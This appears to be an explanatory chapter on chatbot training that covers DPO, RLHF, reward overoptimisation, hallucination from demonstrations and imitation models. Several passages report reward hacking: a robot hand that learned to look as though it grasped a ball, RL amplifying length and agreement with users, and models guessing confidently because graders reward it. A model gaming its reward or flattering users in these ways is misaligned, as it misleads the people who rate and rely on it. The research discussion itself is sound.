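Suppose the chatbot can give only three answers to the egg question. It starts with probabilities of 0.5 for the long correct answer, 0.3 for the short correct one and 0.2 for the one that says twelve minutes. Their rewards are 0, 1 and −1. With β at 1, we multiply 0.5 by *e*⁰, 0.3 by *e*¹ and 0.2 by *e*⁻¹, which gives 0.500, 0.815 and 0.074. We divide each by their total, 1.389, to get the new probabilities.

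| | Reward | Probability at the start | With β = 1 | With β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long correct answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Short correct answer | 1 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Twelve minutes | −1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Average reward | | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| KL divergence from the start | | 0 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

The long answer has a higher reward than the twelve-minute answer but still loses probability, because the short answer's reward is even higher. Halving β raises the average reward from 0.53 to 0.80, but moves the chatbot almost three times as far from its starting point.

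The starting probabilities limit how much the reward can change. If the starting model would never give some answer, no reward can make that answer possible, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. At β = 1, an answer with a starting probability of one in a million would need a reward about 13 points higher than the long answer's to become equally likely. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly shifts probability between answers that the starting model could already give, which is one reason developers usually train on demonstrations first.

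### Direct preference optimization

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used this solution in reverse, to calculate the reward from the best new probabilities and the old ones, up to a constant for each prompt. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives a reward of β ln(π*/π_ref) + β ln *Z*(*x*), where the second term is the constant.

*Z*(*x*) is impractical to calculate because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to one prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another, and the Bradley-Terry model depends only on that difference. In the table, with β at 1, the log ratio is ln(0.587/0.3) = 0.67 for the short answer and ln(0.360/0.5) = −0.33 for the long one. The difference is 1, the same as the difference between their rewards.

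DPO therefore puts the log ratios where the reward used to be in the reward-model loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} \;-\; \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The chatbot's own probabilities now replace the reward model's scores. At the start, π and π_ref are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is ln 2, or 0.69. Each training step raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the other's. The change is larger for pairs that the model still orders wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate.

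In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same best solution, but they learn from different data. In RLHF, the chatbot keeps generating new answers for the reward model to score. DPO uses a fixed set of answer pairs, and the chatbot generates nothing during training. If the chatbot drifts towards a new kind of bad answer, the data may contain no pair that corrects it. In RLHF, the reward model would score that answer, though not necessarily accurately.

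Ideally, the pairs come from the model that DPO starts with. Instead, developers often reuse public datasets whose answers came from another model. If that model isn't available as a starting point, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the preferred answers, so that π_ref is closer to the model that generated the pairs.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a much simpler procedure than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also lists more stable training among its advantages. In the original experiments, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat RLHF with PPO at summarization and single-turn dialogue.

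### What a ranking can teach that a demonstration can't

A demonstration contains only an answer that someone considered good. SFT lowers the probability of every alternative token, without distinguishing harmless alternatives from harmful ones. If a demonstrator explaining how to boil an egg writes "leave it for six minutes", training lowers the probability of both "about" and "twelve" where "six" appears, even though "about six minutes" would have been fine and "twelve minutes" would spoil the egg. Stiennon and colleagues make the same point about summaries, where the loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a change of synonym. A comparison that ranks the six-minute answer above the twelve-minute one supplies this missing information.

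Rankings also apply to whole answers. In the long reply about the egg, each sentence on the history of breakfast may be accurate and well written, and each token may be a likely continuation of the last, but the user has to read three paragraphs before reaching the cooking time. A rater notices this immediately, and the reward covers the complete answer. According to Lambert, SFT updates a model token by token, whereas RLHF tunes complete responses and also indicates which kinds to avoid.

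A disadvantage of ranking is that it doesn't show which words made an answer lose. Working this out is called the credit assignment problem. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) see an advantage in having the training algorithm solve this problem instead of the person. A demonstrator needs to know roughly what the best behaviour is, but a rater only needs to recognise a good result.

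### Why judging is easier than writing

Leike and colleagues base their approach on the assumption that, for many tasks, people find it easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. "Easier" could mean less work or fewer insights, and they compare the idea to measures of difficulty in computer science. Solving a sudoku, for example, can take an hour, but checking a completed grid takes a minute or two.

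Judging an answer can likewise be easier than writing one. A writer has to get the facts, order, length and tone right together, while a rater comparing two finished answers may need to notice only one serious flaw to choose. Paul Christiano and colleagues reported in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) that people found comparisons easier to provide in some domains. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback from a non-expert was enough for their programs to learn most of the tasks they tried.

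A chatbot can therefore learn to write better answers than its demonstrators did. Stiennon and colleagues first trained models on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, then trained them further with human comparisons. Contractors preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the Reddit users' own in 61% of cases. They preferred those from a model ten times as large, trained only on the demonstrations, in 43% of cases. Some of the RLHF models' advantage came from writing longer summaries, but after a correction for length, contractors still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries about 65% of the time. However, the Reddit users were not professional writers, and the researchers couldn't afford an equally large set of high-quality demonstrations for comparison.

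The assumption fails for some tasks. A rater can judge a bare "yes" or "no" only if she knows the answer, in which case she could have given it herself. Leike and colleagues reply that if the user also wants an explanation, judging is again easier than answering, since evaluating an explanation is usually easier than writing one. This only helps if the rater can recognise a bad explanation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) describe a robot hand from earlier research that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. The raters couldn't tell from what they saw whether the hand was holding anything.

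People can also find judging easy and still disagree. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, the researchers agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons, even though they had written the criteria.

### Overoptimisation

The reward model's score is an approximate measure of an answer's quality. At first, training a chatbot to score higher usually makes its answers better, but beyond some point they get worse while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

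Stiennon and colleagues demonstrated this by training summarizers against an early version of their reward model, using a range of KL penalties, and having contractors compare the results with the Reddit users' summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the contractors' preferences fell short of what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with those preferences.

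Measuring the effect in detail would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a model. This "gold" reward model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

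Besides reinforcement learning, they used best-of-*n* sampling, in which a model generates *n* answers and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. This leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score *R* followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a' - b'\ln d)$$

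The constants *a*, *b*, *a*′ and *b*′ depend on the reward model and its training data. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks when *d* is *a*/(2*b*). At twice that distance, it is back at its starting value. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger chatbot gained less from the training than a smaller one, but didn't overoptimise noticeably more.

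### Why the true score falls

Gao and colleagues discuss several ways the proxy and gold scores can diverge, including random error. If a proxy score is the true quality plus some noise, then choosing the highest-scoring answers favours those whose scores were raised by noise, and they turn out worse than predicted. But under the simple kinds of noise the researchers analysed, the true score would still rise with the proxy score, only more slowly, so such noise can't explain the decline in the gold score.

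They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Suppose the ranked answers run from one sentence to three paragraphs, and longer ones are always better. The reward model could learn that length is always good. Reinforcement learning would then train the chatbot to write ten paragraphs instead of three, because they score higher, although no rater ever compared answers that long. OpenAI had seen this happen in other InstructGPT experiments, where optimised models wrote very long answers when a short one would have been better. Reinforcement learning can also amplify other preferences in the rankings, such as a slight preference for answers that agree with the user.

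The KL penalty is supposed to prevent this, but in experiments by Gao and colleagues it only had the same effect as stopping training earlier. A stronger penalty kept the chatbot closer to the starting model but did not raise its gold score at any given distance from that model. They warn that this result could depend on their settings. PPO also limits each update, which may already have had part of the penalty's intended effect.

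Collecting new rankings on the improved chatbot and retraining the reward model should help more, because the reward model then learns from the answers the chatbot now gives. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds adds *b*′*d* ln *k* to the final score. They calculated this from their formula and did not test it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) instead combines several reward models, so that an error in one counts for less.

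The experiment measures how far one reward model, the proxy, departs from another, the gold model. It doesn't measure any gap between the gold model and what people want, so the problem could be worse in practice.

### How far the comparisons allow a chatbot to go

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of ranked data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

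$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}$$

If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of 100 random answers is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9 above. Comparisons give information only about the answers compared, so adding more comparisons widens the choice, but with sharply diminishing returns. The limit on how far the chatbot may diverge from its starting point also restricts improvement, because a chatbot that must stay close can't concentrate on the few best answers, even if the reward model identifies them.

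The smaller of *K* and ln *M* sets the limit. If *K* is well below ln *M*, the developer has collected more comparisons than the chatbot can use. Further optimisation gains nothing when *K* is well above ln *M*, and it risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the allowed divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 only about doubles that logarithm, from 6.4 to 12.6.

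The researchers tested the part of the rule that concerns *M*, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and plain ln *M* explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. The square root fit better in tests with the larger proxies. The evidence for slow, roughly logarithmic growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The researchers selected or reweighted answers that a model had already generated, and left human preferences and real chatbot training to future work.

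### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of three sizes on the Reddit summarization data, using DPO and two related methods, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 judged how often the resulting summaries beat the human-written ones. As the models moved further from their starting point, this win rate rose and then fell, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well.

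With a loose constraint, most models did best about a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data, then declined. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, began to overoptimise almost immediately. Correcting for length didn't prevent the problem, so longer summaries can't be the only cause.

DPO scores no new answers, so the usual explanation for RLHF, that the chatbot generates unfamiliar answers and the reward model scores them wrongly, can't apply directly. Rafailov and colleagues argue instead that the pairs don't constrain the model enough. The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers in a pair have changed relative to each other. Suppose the short egg answer falls from a probability of 0.3 to 0.2, and the twelve-minute answer falls from 0.2 to 0.05. With β at 1, the loss on this pair drops from 0.69 to 0.32, even though the chatbot has become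 less likely to give the good answer. The lost probability has to go to other answers, which may include some that no rater has judged.

In DPO, the probabilities of preferred answers often fall, and this isn't always a bad sign. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, summaries improved as these probabilities fell, up to a point, and then got worse as the probabilities fell further. The training statistics weren't a good guide to where that point was, because neither the DPO loss nor the share of pairs that a model ordered correctly was closely related to the quality of its summaries.

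## What can demonstrations not fix?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce what a demonstrator wrote, regardless of whether the model has the knowledge behind it or what it would otherwise have produced. A chatbot trained this way can learn to invent facts, or to copy the style of an expert answer without the expertise. It can also make more mistakes once it has to continue its own text, and it tends to have the same limits as its demonstrators. In 2023, some researchers argued that reinforcement learning was the way to stop a chatbot inventing facts, but the evidence for this is mixed.

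### Why true answers can teach a model to make things up

Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, was leading a team working on ChatGPT and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2023, according to UC Berkeley. In a talk on hallucinations at Berkeley that year, he argued that demonstrations can cause them even when every demonstrated answer is true.

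The Decoder, a technology news site, reported his examples. One demonstration asks for the genre of Star Wars and answers "Sci-Fi". The base model learned this fact in pretraining, so SFT only teaches it to answer from what it has learned. Another demonstration asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and answers "Solo". If the pretraining text never mentioned the film, SFT teaches the model to name a film even when it has no information about which one is right.

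Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, sets out the argument. If the model merely memorises the answer "Solo", that does no harm, but the model learns only one fact. Developers want it to generalise from its demonstrations to new questions, which here means producing a likely-sounding title whenever someone asks for one. Goldberg limits the argument to questions that the model must answer from its own knowledge, which excludes summarising a text that the user supplies or writing a story.

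This follows from the SFT loss. Suppose many demonstrations correctly state the birthdays of obscure people, and the model has learned none of them. The loss is lowest when the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, which gives an average of ln 365, or 5.90. If the model put half its probability on "I don't know", every date would get half as much and the loss would rise to ln 730, or 6.59. Training therefore pushes the probability of "I don't know" towards zero, and the chatbot confidently states a date that is right about once in 365 attempts.

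Leo Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had described the general problem two years before Schulman's talk. Let *h* be something that the demonstrator knows and the model doesn't, and let *x* be what she writes. The model can only learn the overall probability of *x*:

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Producing text with these probabilities is equivalent to guessing *h*, then writing as though the guess were a fact. The model also learns to ask for missing information only as often as the demonstrator did, although it may need to ask more often. Gao thinks the worst part is that nothing in the answer shows that the model guessed.

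The opposite mismatch occurs when a demonstrator writes "I don't know" in reply to a question the model could have answered, which teaches the model to withhold what it knows. Demonstrators can't easily avoid either mistake, because they don't know what the model learned in pretraining. Using another model as the demonstrator doesn't solve this. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, because it would learn to give answers that depend on knowledge only ChatGPT had.

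### What happened when researchers added new facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, using short factual questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To check which questions the model could already answer, they posed each one with ten different sets of worked examples and collected 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct, which was the case for 36% of the questions.

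They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Early in training, when it had learned few of them, removing them from the data made almost no difference to its accuracy on new questions. As it learned more of them, its accuracy fell. When half the facts were unknown, the model answered 43.0% of test questions correctly at its best point and 38.8% after 50 passes through the data.

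The decline was close to linear. Each time the model learned unknown facts amounting to another tenth of the dataset, its accuracy dropped by about 0.8 percentage points. The same number of known facts raised it by about 0.7 points. After long training on a dataset of only unknown facts, the model's accuracy on questions it had previously answered reliably fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

The damage extended, to a lesser degree, to kinds of question absent from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues take this as support for Schulman's explanation that the model learns a general habit of answering without knowledge.

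In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in newer open models, and their results point to another cause. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on known facts kept out of the training data peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. It stayed stable when they trained the model only on facts it knew.

They then made up places and assigned them to real countries. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds perfectly, but learning a million realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the random identifiers never lowered it by more than 4. With 10,000 new places, names that were half realistic and half random lowered accuracy by an amount between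 the other two.

Kaplan and colleagues argue that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things. If the model were simply learning to answer without knowledge, both kinds of name should have done similar harm. In their account, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also slightly strengthens the link between Greece and names that the model represents similarly, such as Milan. They found that the model's internal representations of real places shifted about twice as far when it trained on realistic names.

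This weakens Schulman's explanation for one kind of error but doesn't refute it. Both experiments mainly counted mistakes on questions that the model had once answered correctly. Schulman's film example concerns whether the model admits it doesn't know or bluffs on a question that it could never answer. A habit of bluffing could also spread mostly to names that resemble those in training, which would partly explain the same pattern.

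### When it pays to answer

Pretraining, as well as demonstrations, can cause a model to invent facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that pretraining alone would do so, even on text without errors. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. Under the paper's assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

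Kalai and colleagues argue that chatbots keep guessing because of later training and testing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. The researchers asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Now suppose that a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −2. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

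$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-2) = 3p - 2$$

This is positive only if *p* is above 2/3. At 90% confidence, answering earns 0.7 points on average, and at 50% it loses half a point. To make answering pay only above some other confidence *t*, the penalty for a wrong answer has to be *t*/(1 − *t*). A threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9. (Kalai and colleagues pair a penalty of 2 with a threshold of 0.75, but by their own formula that threshold needs a penalty of 3.)

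A scoring rule like this can teach a model when to express doubt. Demonstrators can show only how to express it, because they can't see how uncertain the model is. Schulman noted that language models do seem able to estimate whether they know the answer to a simple question. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers, so its guesses lose points mostly where that estimate is low. Training can then teach the model to say "I don't know" when the estimate is low.

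Goldberg points out that reinforcement learning cannot reward a model for saying "I don't know" if the model never says it. Developers therefore need to train the model on a few demonstrations of admitting ignorance first.

Human rankings are also a poor substitute for the scoring rule. A rater who knows the facts will put the correct answer first, "I don't know" second and the wrong answer last. But this order fits rewards of 1, 0 and −0.2 as well as it fits 1, 0 and −2. With a penalty of only 0.2, answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" whenever the chatbot's confidence is above 1/6. In the reward model, the sizes of the gaps depend on how consistently raters choose, which may have little to do with how much harm a wrong answer does. Schulman identified this as a weakness of OpenAI's approach at the time.

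A rater who can't spot an error can't penalise it either. Suppose that raters notice a fraction *q* of wrong answers and give the others full marks. The expected score for answering becomes

$$p + (1-p)(1-3q)$$

If raters catch every error, the threshold is still 2/3. If they catch half, it falls to 1/3, and if they catch a third or fewer, guessing is always the better strategy. Errors are harder to catch in long answers, because most of the content may be right. Schulman's extreme case was a single error in a hundred lines of code. Raters may also like a confident tone for its own sake, which would lower the threshold further.

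Evidence is mixed on whether ranked feedback reduces hallucinations in practice. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which post-training, including RLHF and direct preference optimization (DPO), reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which raters have a good chance of recognising. But OpenAI's chart for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions shows that the model's probabilities were less reliable after reinforcement learning. The pretrained model had been well calibrated, so answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. Gao had expected reinforcement learning to encourage calibration because a consistently overconfident model earns less reward, but this is true only if the reward depends on whether the answer is right.

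One of Goldberg's readers objected that, in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, models trained only on demonstrations made up less information than the RLHF models. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model. Those results come from tasks such as summarization, where the answer should rely on a text in the prompt, so they are weak evidence about gaps in the model's own knowledge.

### Style without capability

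In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results came close to ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tried the same thing in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) and were also impressed at first. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on conversations that ChatGPT's users had posted online and on ChatGPT's answers from other public collections. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged around 70% of the best model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

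Tests with known answers gave different results. The researchers measured factual knowledge with Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google. They also fine-tuned copies of the models on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of this test.

| Model | Base model | After ChatGPT conversations | After short factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
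| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. The conversations made both models worse at the test, and adding more of them didn't improve the models' knowledge, coding or problem solving. The workers' ratings also soon stopped rising with more data, and a larger base model helped much more.

The lower scores may exaggerate how much knowledge the models lost. The test counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches a reference, and Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the conversational training data conflicts with the test format. But even if the models lost no knowledge, the test detected no gain, and the workers still rated them about level with ChatGPT.

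The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens of imitation data, it did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged to have an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model both explained how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. Both gave an introduction, a list of differences and a closing summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitation model's was completely wrong.

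SFT favours style because style appears in every demonstration, whereas each fact appears in only a few. A thousand answers on different subjects can all show how to lay out a list, but perhaps only one explains how actor-critic algorithms work. Much of the knowledge behind ChatGPT's answers came from its pretraining, and the answers contain only a small part of that knowledge. The narrow dataset did better because it covered what the test measured. It may also have helped the models retrieve facts they already had and give them in the short form the test required.

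Ranked feedback can't supply the missing knowledge either, because it mostly shifts probability between answers the model could already give. It can make accurate answers more likely only if the raters can tell which ones are accurate. The crowd workers in this experiment often couldn't, so a reward model trained on their choices would probably have rewarded the imitator's confident, tidy mistakes. Replacing the workers with GPT-4 wouldn't have helped much, because its comparisons showed the same pattern. Gudibande and colleagues recommend expert raters and harder prompts.

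Their title sounds more sweeping than their results. Imitation did make the models better at following instructions, and it made their output less toxic because they copied ChatGPT's cautious style. The researchers conclude that imitation is a good way to avoid paying for new demonstrations if the base model is already strong. Developers of recent open models such as Olmo 3 use a similar approach, with far better base models than were available in early 2023.

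### Drift

SFT is an example of behaviour cloning, in which a program learns to copy what an expert did in each situation. Robotics researchers have long known a weakness of this method, which they usually explain using the example of a car.

Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver. She stays in the middle of her lane, so nearly all the recordings show the road from there. The program copies her well but not perfectly, and on one bend it steers slightly too little. The camera now shows the road from an angle that was rare in the recordings, so the program's next movement is less accurate and takes the car further towards the edge. The driver never made this mistake, so the recordings don't show how to recover from it.

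If the program makes a mistake with probability ε at each of *T* steps, and one mistake can spoil every later step, the expected number of bad steps grows roughly as ε*T*²/2. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 200-token answer would contain about 19 bad tokens on average if each mistake ruined everything after it, compared with 0.2 if each mistake affected only its own token. The usual remedy is to run the program, then have the expert say what she would have done in the situations it reached. This makes the worst case proportional to *T* instead of *T*².

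A chatbot trained only on demonstrations faces the same mismatch, which researchers call exposure bias. In training, it predicts each token from the demonstrator's preceding words, but in use it has to continue from its own. Suppose the demonstrator wrote "leave it for six minutes" about the egg, and the chatbot gives "twelve" a probability of 0.05 in place of "six". In one reply out of twenty, it will write "leave it for twelve" and have to continue from there, and it may well add that this gives a perfectly soft yolk. Schulman counted continuing an earlier mistake as one kind of hallucination.

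But the comparison with driving exaggerates the problem for chat. Most departures from a demonstration aren't mistakes, since an answer that opens with "Boil" instead of "Lower" can be just as good. The base model has also read trillions of tokens, including plenty of clumsy, mistaken and corrected text, so its own errors seldom lead to text completely unlike what it has read. It can even correct itself by writing "Sorry, that should be six minutes." Surveys that Kalai and colleagues cite include exposure bias in a long list of possible causes of hallucination, and it isn't clear how much hallucination it causes. The risk should be greater in long pieces of reasoning or code, where later steps depend on earlier ones.

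Reinforcement learning deals with drift directly, because the chatbot trains on answers it generated itself. If "twelve" leads to a bad reply and the reward model gives that reply a low score, "twelve" becomes less likely. DPO has this advantage only if the ranked answers came from the model being trained.

The benefit comes from training on the model's own text, which doesn't require rankings. In on-policy distillation, the model writes an answer and a stronger model indicates what it would have written at each token. This is close to the driving remedy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on-policy distillation is the optimal method when the expert's feedback is noisy. Demonstrations can also include mistakes followed by corrections. The reasoning text that developers now use for SFT often contains such corrections, marked by words such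 as "wait".

### The demonstrator's ceiling

A model that imitates perfectly is only as good as the people or models it imitates. Gao observes that a model that knows more than its demonstrator will learn to ignore the extra knowledge so that its decisions match the demonstrator's. For example, a model that is better than its demonstrator at mental arithmetic would still use a calculator as often as she did. Gudibande and colleagues likewise describe the copied model's performance as a rough upper limit on the imitator's.

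A chatbot trained on demonstrations can be more reliable than its average demonstrator when the demonstrators make different mistakes. Suppose 70% of them correctly say to boil the egg for six minutes and 30% say twelve. The model learns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so if the software always picks the most probable token, the chatbot will always say six. But if most of the demonstrators say twelve, the chatbot will always say twelve.

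Ranked feedback can train a model to give better answers than people can write, but only as long as people can tell which answers are better. This is how the summarizers OpenAI trained on human comparisons beat summaries written by Reddit users.

SFT treats harmful and harmless alternatives alike, as the egg example showed, and can even push harder against the harmless ones. Raw kidney beans contain a toxin that thorough boiling destroys, so a demonstrator might write, "Boil the beans hard for ten minutes before adding them to the stew." Suppose the model gives "Boil" a probability of 0.9 and "Warm" 0.1, so that one reply in ten could make the user ill. Later in the sentence, it splits its probability evenly between "adding" and "putting", a harmless difference. The loss is 0.11 at "Boil" and 0.69 at "adding", and the push on the demonstrated token's score is five times as strong at "adding".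 Training can never settle that choice, because other demonstrators would have written "putting".

Goldberg considered a related complaint, that SFT penalizes harmless changes of wording, and found it unconvincing because SFT works well in practice. He gave more weight to SFT's lack of negative examples. If demonstrators leave out an important case, a model trained only on good answers may learn the wrong rule, with nothing in its training to reveal the mistake. Judging the model's own attempts can expose it.

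Rankings are still a crude measure of severity. If 95 out of 100 raters prefer the safe recipe to the dangerous one, and 95 out of 100 prefer a correctly spelled reply to a misspelled one, the reward model learns the same difference in reward, 2.94, in both cases. In a later talk, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) described the method as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get.

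### What better demonstrations can do

Developers can fix part of the knowledge mismatch without ranked feedback. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the unknown half of their dataset of half known and half unknown facts with "I don't know". The table shows the results per 100 test questions at the best point in training, along with the score of +1, 0 and −2.

| Demonstrated answer for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score |
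|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 | −71.0 |
| "I don't know" | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 | −8.6 |

The model that declined to answer some questions gave fewer than half as many wrong answers. It also gave fewer right ones, so an ordinary accuracy test would rank it lower. Kalai and colleagues criticize tests for rewarding guessing in this way. Long training no longer made the model's answers less accurate, though it declined to answer slightly more often. This is evidence against the strong claim that SFT can't teach a model when to express doubt. However, Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, on short questions similar to the ones in training.

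Removing the unknown facts also prevented most of the damage from long training. Stopping early did too, but it may conflict with other goals, because OpenAI's raters liked InstructGPT's first-stage models better after many passes through the demonstrations.

How well the model knows the remaining facts also matters. Training on facts that it got right only some of the time gave 43.6% accuracy on the full test, compared with 40.5% for facts that it always got right, which might seem the safer choice. The improvement came mostly from other half-known facts, where accuracy was 69.9% instead of 60.1%, apparently because the model had learned to make better use of what it knew.

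If developers do want to add new facts, they can limit how much training changes everything else. Kaplan and colleagues first trained a model briefly on known facts and froze a copy. They then trained it on new facts with a penalty for moving its token probabilities away from the copy's, much like the KL penalty in RLHF. The penalty cut the drop in accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the penalty. In training on Alpaca's ordinary chat demonstrations, the penalty cut the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7 without making the answers less helpful.

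Matching demonstrations to a model's knowledge takes a lot of work. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model answers to sort their questions, and the method would be harder to apply to long answers, which may mix known and unknown facts. The labels are also specific to one model. "I don't know" may be the right demonstration for a small model but the wrong one for a larger model that has learned the fact, so developers would have to test the next model and relabel the data. These demonstrations therefore lose one of their main advantages over ranked feedback, that they can be reused with later models.

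## How much does ranked feedback add, and what causes the gain?

In early comparisons, human raters clearly preferred chatbots trained on demonstrations and rankings to chatbots trained on demonstrations alone. The cause of this gain is less clear, because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) simultaneously adds new data, scores whole answers instead of single tokens, and trains the model on its own answers. Later experiments vary these factors separately, but most of them replace the human rankings with something cheaper.

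### InstructGPT's win rates

Ouyang and colleagues compared the full 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model with a GPT-3 of the same size fine-tuned on demonstrations. Raters preferred InstructGPT in 73.4% of comparisons. They preferred it to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt 71% of the time. Contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

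The Bradley-Terry model can roughly convert these win rates into differences in reward. InstructGPT's win rate of 73.4% over the model trained on demonstrations corresponds to a difference of 1.0, and its 85% over GPT-3 corresponds to 1.7. On this scale, the stage that used rankings covers a little under 60% of the distance between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. But the win rate of 71% over GPT-3 with worked examples corresponds to 0.9, which would put that model slightly above the one trained on demonstrations, and Ouyang and colleagues found the opposite order. The margins of error, two to four percentage points, are wide enough to explain this inconsistency. The rankings probably supplied about half of the gain, but the data don't support a more exact figure.

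Training on demonstrations and rankings took far less computation than pretraining. GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the demonstrations took 4.9, and training InstructGPT with reinforcement learning took 60. These figures don't include the contractors' work. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so demonstrations and rankings together improved the responses more, in the raters' judgment, than a hundredfold increase in size. In Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 summarization experiments, rankings likewise more than made up for a tenfold difference in size.

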